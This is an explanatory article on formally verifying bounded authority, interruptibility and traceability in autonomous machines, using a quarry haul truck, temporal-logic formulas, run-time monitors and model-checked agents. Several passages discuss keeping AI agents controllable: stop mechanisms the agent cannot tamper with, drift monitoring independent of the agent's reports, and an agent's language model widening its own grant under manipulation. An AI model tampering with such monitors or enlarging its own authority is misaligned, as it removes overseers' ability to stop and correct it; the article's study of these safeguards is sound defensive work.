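# Formal verification of governance properties in safety-critical autonomous systems

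## What governance properties are and what a proof about them says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers use it on processors, and programmers have used it on operating systems and cryptographic software. Governance properties are requirements about who may direct an autonomous machine and within what limits, how people can stop it, and what record it keeps of its decisions.

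A dispatcher assigns a driverless haul truck in a quarry to carry stone from the loading face to the crusher until 18:00, at no more than 36 kilometres an hour. The truck works out for itself how to do that among excavators, other trucks and people on foot. This raises the questions of what the truck may do, whether someone can stop it, and, if it turns up on the wrong road, whether anyone can find out afterwards who or what decided that it should go there. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) would count such a truck as autonomous, because people tell it what to achieve and it decides how, with little intervention and in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. They would call an assembly robot only automated if its builders control every condition it meets.

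Bounded authority means the system takes only actions that a valid, current grant allows. The dispatcher's assignment is a grant with a route, a speed limit and an end time. A truck that sets off at 18:05, after the end time, has exceeded its authority even if it makes no driving errors.

Interruptibility means that an authorised stop command brings the system to a defined safe state within a stated time, and that only an authorised party can resume it. The safe state is the condition the machine should reach when it stops or fails. For the truck, this may be stationary with the brakes on. An aircraft in flight cannot stop in place, so its designers have to choose another safe state, perhaps a holding pattern or a landing at the nearest airfield.

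Traceability means that an investigator can follow every action back to the decision, the inputs, the rules and the authority behind it.

Governance properties differ from collision avoidance. A rule like "keep ten metres from any person" concerns the truck's position relative to the objects around it, which an observer could measure. Bounded authority concerns what the truck is permitted to do, which depends on people and institutions and is not something a camera can detect. A truck can enter a part of the quarry where nobody sent it without hitting anything, and it can hit an excavator while keeping to its assigned road and speed. Interruptibility is closer to ordinary safety, since a truck that obeys a stop command on a blind bend creates a new hazard.

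Leahy and colleagues argue that once a machine makes the decisions, verification must cover legal and ethical requirements, which engineers used to leave to the design office. This is because the machine's compliance then depends on how it behaves in each situation. They propose translating such requirements into functional ones, meaning statements about behaviour that someone can test or prove. The three governance properties are good candidates for this translation.

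"Traceability" also has an older meaning in engineering. Developers trace each requirement to the part of the design, the code and the test that fulfil it, so that an auditor can check that none was missed. These records exist before the truck is driven. The governance property concerns a particular event, such as a left turn, and a manufacturer with complete requirement-to-code records may still not know why the truck made that turn. Below, "traceability" without a qualifier means the chain from action to decision. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US workshops, calls it critical to be able to trace a failure to its root cause. It adds that determinism makes this easier, because if the system always acts the same way in the same state, an investigator can restore the state and reproduce the decision.

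### Where the demands come from

In February 2020 the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced five principles for military AI, including "governable" and "traceable". Under "governable", the department commits to building systems that it can disengage or deactivate when they show unintended behaviour. This principle requires interruptibility but does not specify a time limit, a safe state or who may restart the machine. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. This is closer to the older engineering sense of traceability than to the tracing of individual actions.

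It is unclear how much influence these principles still have. The department now keeps the announcement in a historical collection. Defense One (2026) reported in January that the new Pentagon AI strategy treats "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that by October officials were telling a congressional watchdog that the department's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines.

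European law is more specific. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state". The article does not specify a time limit for stopping or who may resume operation. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logs over the system's lifetime, detailed enough to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified a result. For other systems, a log could apparently satisfy the wording without showing on whose authority the machine acted.

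Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 2026, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates (Annex I). Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

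The later date applies less directly to vehicles, aircraft and heavy machinery because they are listed in Section B of Annex I, whose products are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act. Motor vehicles and civil aircraft were there from the start, and the European Parliament and Council have now moved machinery there too. In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The maker of the quarry truck will therefore have to meet the duties to log and to allow a stop under machinery law, in wording that the regulation leaves to the Commission.

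The fullest statement of the demands, which has no legal force, comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), and its companion report. The Consensus sets out research priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and the companion report lists ten principles for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through software tools. Under the interruptibility principle, human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The practical advice is to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning. Two further principles closely match the other properties. "Least privilege" limits an agent to the minimum its current task needs, and Bengio and colleagues note that no jurisdiction yet enforces this as regulation. "Traceable identity"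 means that people can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. The companion report was written for software, and not all of it applies to heavy machines. For example, an agent can often reverse a change to a file, but a truck that has tipped out its load cannot reverse that action.

### Models, specifications and proofs

Testing alone cannot show that a machine meets such demands. Leahy and colleagues point out that autonomous systems face too many different situations to test exhaustively. Road statistics do not solve the problem either, because a company would have to run unverified vehicles for a very long time to confirm a rate below one accident per million hours of driving.

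Formal verification requires a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a specification, which states precisely, usually in logic, what the system must or must not do. Suppose a model of the truck's stopping logic records the truck's mode (driving, braking or parked), whether a stop order is in force, and whether the latest go-ahead came from the dispatcher or the truck's own route planner. The model then has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states, plus rules for moving between them. The specification might be that after a stop order the truck does not drive again until the dispatcher releases it.

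Model checking is an automatic search through all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the specification. The program starts from the initial state, applies every rule that could fire, records each new state it reaches, and continues until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. For the truck, it might find that the dispatcher orders a stop, the truck brakes and parks, the route planner restarts after a fault and issues a new route, and the truck drives off. A test driver might never happen to restart the planner at that moment. The search will find this sequence as long as the model includes planner restarts. Large models are hard to check because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, and thirty variables give about a billion. Engineers therefore simplify the model or use techniques that handle many states at once.

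Theorem proving means building a proof that a computer checks step by step. A common pattern is to show that a property holds at the start and that every possible step of the system preserves it, so it holds for runs of any length. Since the reasoning uses symbols instead of individual states, one proof can cover every speed or any number of trucks. Theorem proving has traditionally required skilled labour, because somebody has to understand why the system works and write that reasoning in a form the proof tool can check.

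The time limit on a stop makes a small example. Assume that the truck never exceeds *v* = 10 metres per second (the 36 kilometres an hour in its assignment), that at most *d* = 0.5 seconds pass between the command and the brakes taking hold, and that the brakes then always slow the truck by at least *b* = 2 metres per second, every second. The longest possible time to a standstill is

*d* + *v*/*b* = 0.5 + 10/2 = 5.5 seconds,

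so a specification that allows six seconds holds. On wet clay the brakes may achieve only half that deceleration, and the truck then needs 10.5 seconds. The proof contains no mistake. One of its assumptions is false on wet clay, and the proof never covered that case.

Every formal verification result shows that if certain assumptions hold, the model satisfies the specification. Engineers have to use measurement and judgement to assess whether the assumptions are true, whether the model resembles the truck, and whether the specification captures what the dispatcher wanted. Sometimes they can verify the software itself, but Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that for many complex systems, a proof about a simplified model is the best available.

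The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold for the real system. For a proof about the truck's stop, it includes the brakes, the radio link, the processor, the compiler that turned the program into machine instructions, and the proof tool. Governance properties enlarge the trusted base. For example, a proof that the truck acts only on valid grants also depends on the clock used to tell when it is 18:00, the cryptographic keys that identify the dispatcher, and whoever keeps the list of dispatchers up to date.

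### The layers of an autonomous machine

Designers usually divide an autonomous machine into layers. The sensing layer turns signals from cameras, radar and satellite positioning into a description of the scene, such as a person thirty metres ahead. The decision layer selects what to do. The control layer converts that choice into steering angles and brake pressures many times a second, and the actuation layer carries them out with motors, valves and brakes.

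A rule for the whole machine spans these layers. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. In the sensor layer, this requirement concerns patterns in a signal; in the decision layer, a choice between actions; and in the execution layer, physical motion. Each layer needs its own kind of mathematics. Verification within one layer may be feasible, but combining the results into a claim about the whole vehicle is much harder.

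Learned components, usually neural networks, add to the difficulty because their behaviour comes from training. They are best suited to sensing, because nobody can write down by hand what a person looks like in pixels, but designers also use them to make decisions. Topcu and colleagues warn that training can instil unsafe behaviour and that the result can be excessively complex. A programmer's rule for handling a stop order may be short enough for a proof to cover line by line, whereas a trained network has millions of numbers and no written rule to check.

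Governance properties also span more than one layer. Checking a grant belongs to the decision layer, but enforcing a limit on where the truck may go depends on the truck knowing where it is. If the positioning fails, the truck can leave its permitted road while its log records full compliance. A stop order has to pass down through the layers to the brakes.

### From design time to operation

A design-time guarantee is a property that engineers prove before release, under stated assumptions. One assumption is the operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the system is approved to work. The truck then spends years in a quarry that changes shape every week, while its brakes wear and its maker updates its software. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry about software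 agents, which accumulate memory as they work and may drift from the behaviour that was approved. They want monitoring for such drift to be independent of the agent's own reports.

A run-time monitor, a program that checks a running system against a specification, only partly closes the gap. Leahy and colleagues describe a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as fast as they should. The monitor can detect this, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop. Engineers have to identify the right fallback and verify it separately. It is also hard to tell whether a machine has left its operating domain or its model described that domain wrongly.

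Researchers and engineers have four main views on how to get a guarantee that holds once a system is in use. Some would prove the decision-making software correct before release, because that software exercises the authority in question. Others would leave it unproved and verify a much smaller component beside it, either a guard that can override the machine's motion or a permission gate that checks authority before an action goes ahead. A third group favours assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They revise the argument as the machine and its surroundings change, and they treat proofs as one kind of evidence among several. Sceptics doubt that a proof about a model establishes much about a machine in operation, and they point to faults found in verified software.

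## How authority, interruption and traceability are written as formal requirements

Engineers have to write a governance property as a specification before they can prove it or check it on a running machine. For autonomous machines they often use temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. A temporal formula is true or false of a run, the sequence of states that a machine passes through. For the quarry truck, each state might include its speed and position, the messages that have arrived and the grants in force.

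### The operators

"Always", written G, means that a statement is true now and at every later moment of the run. "Eventually", written F, means that a statement is true now or at some later moment. "Until", written U, means that one statement stays true up to a moment when a second becomes true. Requirements about records also need an operator that refers to the past. "Once", written P, means that a statement is true now or was true at some earlier moment.

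*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes two extensions that matter for stopping a machine. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so F≤6 can mean "within six seconds". Computation tree logic covers all the runs that could branch from a given state, using the operators A ("on every path") and E ("on some path").

Logicians also distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A run that violates a safety property does so by some definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The truck never exceeds 36 kilometres an hour" is a safety property. "The truck eventually reaches the crusher" is a liveness property, because however long the truck has been stationary, it may still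 arrive. Adding a deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property, because if the truck must reach the crusher within twenty minutes and hasn't done so by then, the run has failed for good. "Safety" in this sense doesn't refer to injury, so "The truck never works on Sundays" is also a safety property.

### The three formulas

Bounded authority becomes:

G ( act(*a*) → there is a grant *g* with valid(*g*) and covers(*g*, *a*) )

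The authority requirement is that whenever the truck carries out an action, some valid grant covers that action. A grant is valid if it was issued by somebody entitled to issue it, the current time is between its start and end times, and nobody has revoked it. It covers an action if the action is within the grant's route, speed limit and other terms.

The effect of an authority requirement depends on what counts as an action. If "act" is true only at the moment the truck sets off, a truck that leaves at 17:59 can drive all evening on a grant that ended at 18:00. The definition must therefore include every moment of motion, including rolling downhill with the engine off. Schneider gives the same warning about software in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file works as intended only if the definition of "send" includes every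 way the program can send, some of which may be hidden deep in the code.

Interruptibility becomes:

G ( stop → F≤T ( safe W resume ) )

The formula means that whenever an authorised stop command arrives, the truck must reach its safe state within *T* seconds and stay there until an authorised party resumes it. The W stands for "weak until", which doesn't require the second event to happen. An ordinary "until" would require somebody to resume the truck eventually, so if the quarry scrapped the truck after a stop, that would count as a violation. The definition of "resume" should require that the dispatcher issued the command after the stop. Otherwise, a go-ahead from earlier in the day that the radio link delivers late would release the truck.

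Traceability becomes:

G ( act(*a*) → there is a record *r* with names(*r*, *a*) and intact(*r*) and P write(*r*) )

The formula requires that whenever the truck carries out an action, an intact record already exists that names the decision behind the action and the person who granted the authority for it. Someone could still erase the record a minute after the action, so a second formula has to require that each record stays intact for as long as an investigator might need it.

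Engineers can easily get the order of events wrong in such formulas. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F ( kitchen and F office ), meaning "eventually the robot is in the kitchen, and at that point or later it is in the office". A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula, even though it visits the office first. The specification also needs the clause "not in the office until in the kitchen". An engineer who wrote traceability as "eventually a record, and after it the action" would make the same mistake. A truck could then tip its load, write the record and tip another load without violating the formula.

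Menghi and colleagues found that most of the 441 robot mission requirements they collected for their evaluation were ambiguous. They propose a catalogue of 22 patterns, from which engineers could have built 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications. The patterns concern where robots move and what they do there, so governance properties would probably need their own catalogue.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

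Interruptibility requires that after a stop command *every* path reaches the safe state in time. The formula AG EF halt is weaker, because it requires only that some path leads to a halt from every state the system can reach. A truck with a disconnected stop button satisfies it if the truck could halt for some other reason, such as an empty fuel tank. A model checker would then report that the formula holds even though the truck ignores stop commands. The formula is suitable for a requirement that Yin and colleagues mention, that a robot should always have an exit path to a safe region, although it need not take that path.

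A stop requirement can also hold vacuously. The formula has the form "if a stop command arrives, then …", which is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose the engineer who built the model left out the radio receiver, so that no stop command can ever arrive. The model checker will then confirm the stop requirement, as it would any other requirement of the same form, whatever follows the "then". The remedy is a second check, for which "on some path" is the right operator: from every state in which the truck is driving, there is some path on which a stop command arrives next.

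The same gap can occur in the quarry itself. If the radio link is down when the dispatcher presses the button, no command arrives, so the truck has not violated the requirement. An engineer can instead measure the time limit from the button press, but then a truck with no radio link can meet the requirement only if it treats radio silence as a stop command.

A truck that stays parked with its brakes on satisfies all three governance formulas. It meets the authority bound, for example, because it never acts without a grant. Schneider describes the general pattern, in which ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a system with no behaviour at all satisfies every policy of this kind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in tests of software agents, a mechanism that denies every request gets a perfect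 score for blocking attacks but makes the agent useless. The specification therefore also needs to require action, for example that the truck starts work within a minute of receiving a valid grant, unless a stop is in force.

The three formulas can also conflict, because braking is itself an action. Taken literally, the authority formula rules out braking after 18:00 because no grant covers it, and the traceability formula rules out braking when the log is full because the truck cannot write a record first. In either case, the truck cannot obey a stop command without breaking another rule. The simplest solution is a standing grant to enter the safe state at any time, with permission to write the record afterwards.

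These errors are in the formalisation rather than the proof, so a better proof tool will not find them. Schneider advises examining the formalisation by deriving its consequences, trying it on particular scenarios or turning it into a prototype, and looking for results that conflict with the informal requirement. The truck with no engine is a useful first scenario.

### What a monitor can enforce

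A proof about a model covers all of the model's runs, but a run-time monitor observes only one run, and only the part that has already happened. Schneider studied mechanisms that can only watch the steps of a run and halt the system just before a violation. Such a mechanism has to evaluate each run on its own, without knowing the future, and any rejection has to come after a finite time. Schneider showed that any policy such a mechanism can enforce must be a safety property.

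This rules out AG EF halt, which is about paths the truck could have taken but did not. It also rules out "eventually reaches the crusher". Restrictions on information flow are ruled out too, because whether somebody can infer a secret from what a system does depends on what the system would have done had the secret been different, and one run cannot show that.

The authority and traceability formulas concern only the present and the past, so a monitor can check them as the truck runs, often with very little memory. To enforce "after a stop, no driving until an authorised resume", a monitor can have two states, released and stopped. A stop command moves it to stopped, and an authorised resume moves it back. The stopped state has no transition for a drive command, so the monitor blocks any such command the truck is about to carry out. Schneider calls such a device a security automaton and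 sees no obstacle to using it in safety-critical systems. It also requires that every relevant step pass through the monitor and that the system under watch be unable to alter the monitor.

Deadlines are harder to enforce. "Nobody waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that no monitor of this kind can enforce it, because halting a program does not stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into an exact criterion in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They divide events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a policy only if it can always prevent the step that completes a violation.

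Basin and colleagues compare two policies. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and refusing logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run is still compliant, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick then violates the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

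"Stop within *T* seconds" is like the second policy. A monitor that checks only for a missed deadline can report the failure to an investigator, but it can't prevent it. To prevent it, the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule about something it controls, such as "from the moment a stop command arrives, no engine power and full brakes". Enforcing interruptibility at run time therefore depends on a design-time proof, completed before release, that the brakes will always stop a truck that follows the stricter rule within *T* seconds.

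### The haul truck in numbers

The estimate of 5.5 seconds for the quarry truck left out one delay. Suppose that the truck's monitor looks for new messages every *p* = 0.1 seconds, so that a stop command can wait that long before the monitor reads it. With the earlier figures for top speed (*v* = 10), link delay (*d* = 0.5) and braking (*b* = 2), the longest time from command to standstill is

*p* + *d* + *v*/*b* = 0.1 + 0.5 + 10/2 = 5.6 seconds.

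In that time the truck covers at most

*v*(*p* + *d*) + *v*²/(2*b*) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres.

It travels the first 6 metres at full speed, before the brakes take hold. With *T* set at six seconds, the stop formula holds.

On a wet slope where the brakes slow the truck by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs 0.6 + 10 = 10.6 seconds and 6 + 50 = 56 metres to stop. If an excavator is 40 metres ahead, the truck hits it, though it would have stopped in time on dry ground. As on wet clay, the proof is still valid but its assumption about the brakes is false. The proved statement is then vacuously true, like a requirement about a command that never arrives, and the dispatcher's guarantee has failed.

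A monitor that measures deceleration would detect the problem only after braking has begun. One second after the brakes take hold, the truck is still moving at 9 metres per second and needs another nine seconds and about 40 metres to stop. A lower speed limit on wet ground is better because it takes effect before anyone presses the button. At 5 metres per second on the wet slope, the truck stops in 0.6 + 5 = 5.6 seconds and 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres, so a limit of 18 kilometres an hour restores the six-second guarantee. The quarry then needs a reliable way to tell when the ground is wet.

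The end of a grant raises the same difficulty as a stop. If the truck is still moving when the clock reaches 18:00, that clock tick completes the violation, and no monitor can prevent the tick. The clock is on board, so there is no link delay, and on dry ground the truck needs 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 seconds to stop. For the truck to be at a standstill by 18:00, the monitor must order the stop by 17:59:54.9, while the grant still permits driving.

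### Authority that passes through several hands

So far the dispatcher has given the truck its grant directly. In a larger operation, a mine manager authorises the dispatcher, who authorises a fleet-management program, which assigns the truck. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a rule for such chains: the authority at the end is the intersection of what each link holds, leaving out anything that has expired. In symbols, if the links hold the sets of permissions *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ, the effective authority is

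*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ.

Suppose the manager allows the dispatcher to use all haul roads at up to 50 km/h until 22:00. The dispatcher allows the program to use the north road at up to 36 km/h until 18:00. Because of a fault, the program assigns the truck the north and east roads at up to 40 km/h until 20:00. The truck may still use only the north road, at up to 36 km/h, until 18:00. Tallam criticizes existing authorization systems for typically checking only the most recent caller. A truck that did the same would accept the program's assignment and take the east road.

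Under the intersection rule, a faulty or compromised link can withhold authority but cannot add any. If the manager withdraws the dispatcher's permission, the truck loses its authority the next time it evaluates the chain. Tallam argues for these guarantees from the design's structure but has not proved them formally. The set theory is the easy part of a proof, because an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its sets lacks. A proof for a real system would also have to show that every link is genuine and that the machine evaluates the whole chain each time it acts.

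The intersection rule limits how much authority a chain can convey, but not who ends up with it. If the dispatcher and every later recipient may pass permissions on, the manager might want to know whether a contractor's truck could ever obtain the right to enter the blasting area.

### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions on a shared computer as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a sequence of elementary operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command could check that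 one user owns a file and, if so, enter the right to read it in a second user's cell for that file.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Some leaks are intended, since owners should be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing the trusted subjects from the table, then asking whether the remaining subjects could leak a given right through any sequence of commands starting from that table.

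They proved that this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which puts the cells in order. A right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol in its cell. Another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading, represents the machine's current state. For each step the machine can take, a command deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and it was already known that no algorithm can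 decide for all Turing machines whether they reach it.

Harrison and colleagues stress that the result does not rule out proving that a particular system is free of leaks, or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. They give two such classes. The question is decidable if every command consists of a single elementary operation, but they admit that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the table then has finitely many possible contents, but an answer probably takes exponential time in the worst case. A quarry with 3 dispatchers, 10 trucks and 4 kinds of right has a table of 13 × 13 cells and 676 yes-or-no entries, which allows more than 10²⁰⁰ different tables, although the commands would usually make most of these unreachable.

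Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof for single-operation commands wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds. They also showed that a question closer to the manager's is undecidable in general: whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right to a particular object, if it lacked that right at the start.

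Other restrictions make the answer easy to compute. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, a computer security textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. For the quarry, the obvious choice is a fixed list of dispatchers and trucks, with a rule that only dispatchers may issue grants and nobody may pass one on. The manager can then answer the question by reading the list of dispatchers. This design is less flexible because it rules out longer chains of grants, but that seems reasonable for a machine that weighs a hundred tonnes.

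### Which authorization requirements can be formalised

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on software agents that act through tools such as payment services and databases. They propose seven requirements for authorizing such agents and assess how far each one can be stated and verified formally.

| Requirement | What it demands | Can it be formalised? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every action leads back to a verified chain of people and agents | Yes |
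| Explicit delegation | Each grant states its operations, recipients, time and purpose | In part |
| Monotonic attenuation | No link passes on more than it received | Yes |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent can learn by combining sources | Hardest of the seven |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task and can be revoked | In part |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent control checks every action first | Yes |
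| Tamper-resistant audit | Records are protected and lead back to a person | Yes |

The four properties that can be formalised closely resemble formulas already given here. The intersection rule enforces monotonic attenuation. Runtime enforcement is a safety property, "no action without a check", which a model checker can verify on a simplified model of the workflow. Attributability and tamper-resistant audit together come close to the traceability formula. All four can be formalised in principle, but Surapani and colleagues do not write out the formulas or prove that any system satisfies them.

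Aggregation bounds are hardest for much the same reason that Schneider's monitors could not enforce information-flow policies. An agent permitted to read a person's calendar, location and email separately may infer from the combination something that none of them discloses. Existing methods can track which sources contributed to a result, but not what the result reveals. This probably matters less for a haul truck, whose permissions mostly concern movement.

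The two partial cases fail at the same point. A program can check that a grant exists and has not expired, but not that it expresses what the person wanted or that its expiry time matches the real end of the task. In one example from Surapani and colleagues' review, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The resulting grant allows a payment of up to $1,500 for that destination and date, and the agent finds a flight for $847. If it had booked a different flight at $1,400, the payment would have been within the limit, but the user would not have got the cheapest flight.

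A person or a program must translate the request into the grant. If the agent's own language model does this, it writes the policy that is supposed to constrain it, and an attacker who can manipulate its input can obtain a wider grant. Surapani and colleagues identify three options: the system proposes limits in plain language and the user approves or narrows them, an organisation approves standard templates in advance, or researchers develop a formal semantics for natural-language requests. None of these yet has a proved guarantee. This is difficult because the description must be simple enough for a non-expert to check and precise enough for a machine to enforce. Cryptography does not help with this, since a signature proves which key approved a task, not that the key holder foresaw a particular action.

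The quarry avoids most of this problem as long as the dispatcher fills in a form, in effect one of those templates, with a route, a speed limit and an end time. The problem returns if the dispatcher can tell the fleet program to "clear the north face before the rain" and the program has to work out which roads, speeds and hours that allows.

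## First view: verify the decision-making software before release

Once engineers have written down what a machine may do, they can try to prove that its software complies. The first view is that they should do this before release, for the program that makes the machine's decisions. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes putting a machine's important choices into one explicit program and proving that the program never chooses an option that, given the information it has, leads to something bad.

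They aim to prove that the software makes the right decision given what it has registered, not that things will turn out well. One of their examples is a satellite that has to stay on a set path. No proof about its software can guarantee this, because a broken fuel line could push the satellite off course. But a proof can show that once the program registers that the satellite has left its path, it adopts the goal of returning. The equivalent for the quarry truck would be a proof that the software always orders full braking once it has registered a stop command, whether or not the brakes then work.

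Part of the reason is practical, because no model of the world is exact and so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Fisher and colleagues also compare the program with a person. People generally consider a driver safe if she competently picks the safest option she can see, even though she may be mistaken about what is around the corner. Safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, whereas engineers can examine a program's choices in detail.

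The approach separates failures caused by bad information from those caused by bad decisions. If the truck enters a closed road because its positioning system gave the wrong location, the information was at fault. The proof should rule out the truck entering when the location is right. Somebody still has to analyse how reliable the information is, but that is probably easier for bounded authority than for collision avoidance. The validity of a grant depends mostly on messages, keys and a clock, which software can check more reliably than it can recognise a person in a cloud of dust.

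### Model checking an agent

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write the decision-making program as a belief-desire-intention agent. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The terms are metaphors, but they describe a useful feature of these programs, which explicitly store the reasons for each action.

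The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, when a delivery goal arrives, one plan might start the quarry truck driving if the program has the belief that the grant is valid and no belief that a stop is in force.

A later paper with the same title, Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example. A vehicle has two plans, "if there is an obstacle, stop" and "if there is a path, follow it". The program must try to stop whenever it has the belief that there is an obstacle. Other software reduces the sensor data to two yes-or-no beliefs, so there are four cases to check. Three meet the requirement. In the fourth, there is both an obstacle and a path, and the outcome depends on which plan has priority. If the programmer gave priority to the path, the vehicle drives on, and the model checker reports this case as a counterexample.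 Dennis says the errors her group finds are typically of this kind, in which several things happen at once.

The search works the same way for a realistic program but takes many steps. The group's model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's code inside a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. Whenever the agent takes in information, the checker tries every combination of beliefs that the sensors and radio could deliver, including physically impossible sequences. It follows one branch until the branch ends, returns to a state it has already checked, or violates the requirement. It then backs up to the last point where the input could have been different and tries the next possibility. If it finds a violation, it prints the states that led there. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every sequence of those inputs, so the proof needs no theory of how the world behaves,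 though it does need a complete list of the inputs.

This generality makes verification slow. Dennis reports on a cruise control with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That gives 16 combinations at every step, and the check took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Her group then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the check to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes, but the proof now held only if the driver behaved as assumed. They therefore generated a run-time monitor from the same assumptions, and in a motorway simulation it raised a warning when the driver broke them.

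### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The largest set of requirements in this line of work comes from aviation. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote an agent called the Executive to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft. It repeatedly polls seven subsystems for updates, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and a sensor for nearby aircraft. They checked the Executive against 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots, and 15 from interviews with experts about "airmanship", the unwritten habits of a competent pilot.

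One of the rules concerns bounded authority. An aircraft may not taxi without permission from the aerodrome, which Webster and colleagues formalised as:

G ( B(taxiing) → B(taxi clearance given) )

Here B means that the Executive believes the statement in brackets. Similar formulas were verified for lining up on the runway and taking off. The taxiing formula resembles the general one for bounded authority, but it refers to a belief about a grant instead of the grant itself. So if the controller cancels the clearance and the message is lost, the aircraft can taxi without permission and still satisfy the formula.

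The study established less about interruptibility. The Executive can receive an order to stop only if it asks air traffic control for instructions. One property is that it never permanently stops asking, but this sets no limit on the time between requests. Webster and colleagues also assumed that a remote pilot could take control at any moment, but did not model this override.

The most instructive result came when Webster and colleagues checked that the Executive would eventually delete each belief about the fuel level, so that it would not keep an old reading beside a new one. After 28 states, in 5 minutes and 41 seconds, the model checker found a violation in which the aircraft had landed and parked at Sumburgh airport with a fuel reading still in memory. The program received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. With two readings in memory, it could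 have approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After a small correction to one plan, the checker covered 365 states in just under two hours and found no violation. A truck that failed to delete an expired grant would have the same kind of fault.

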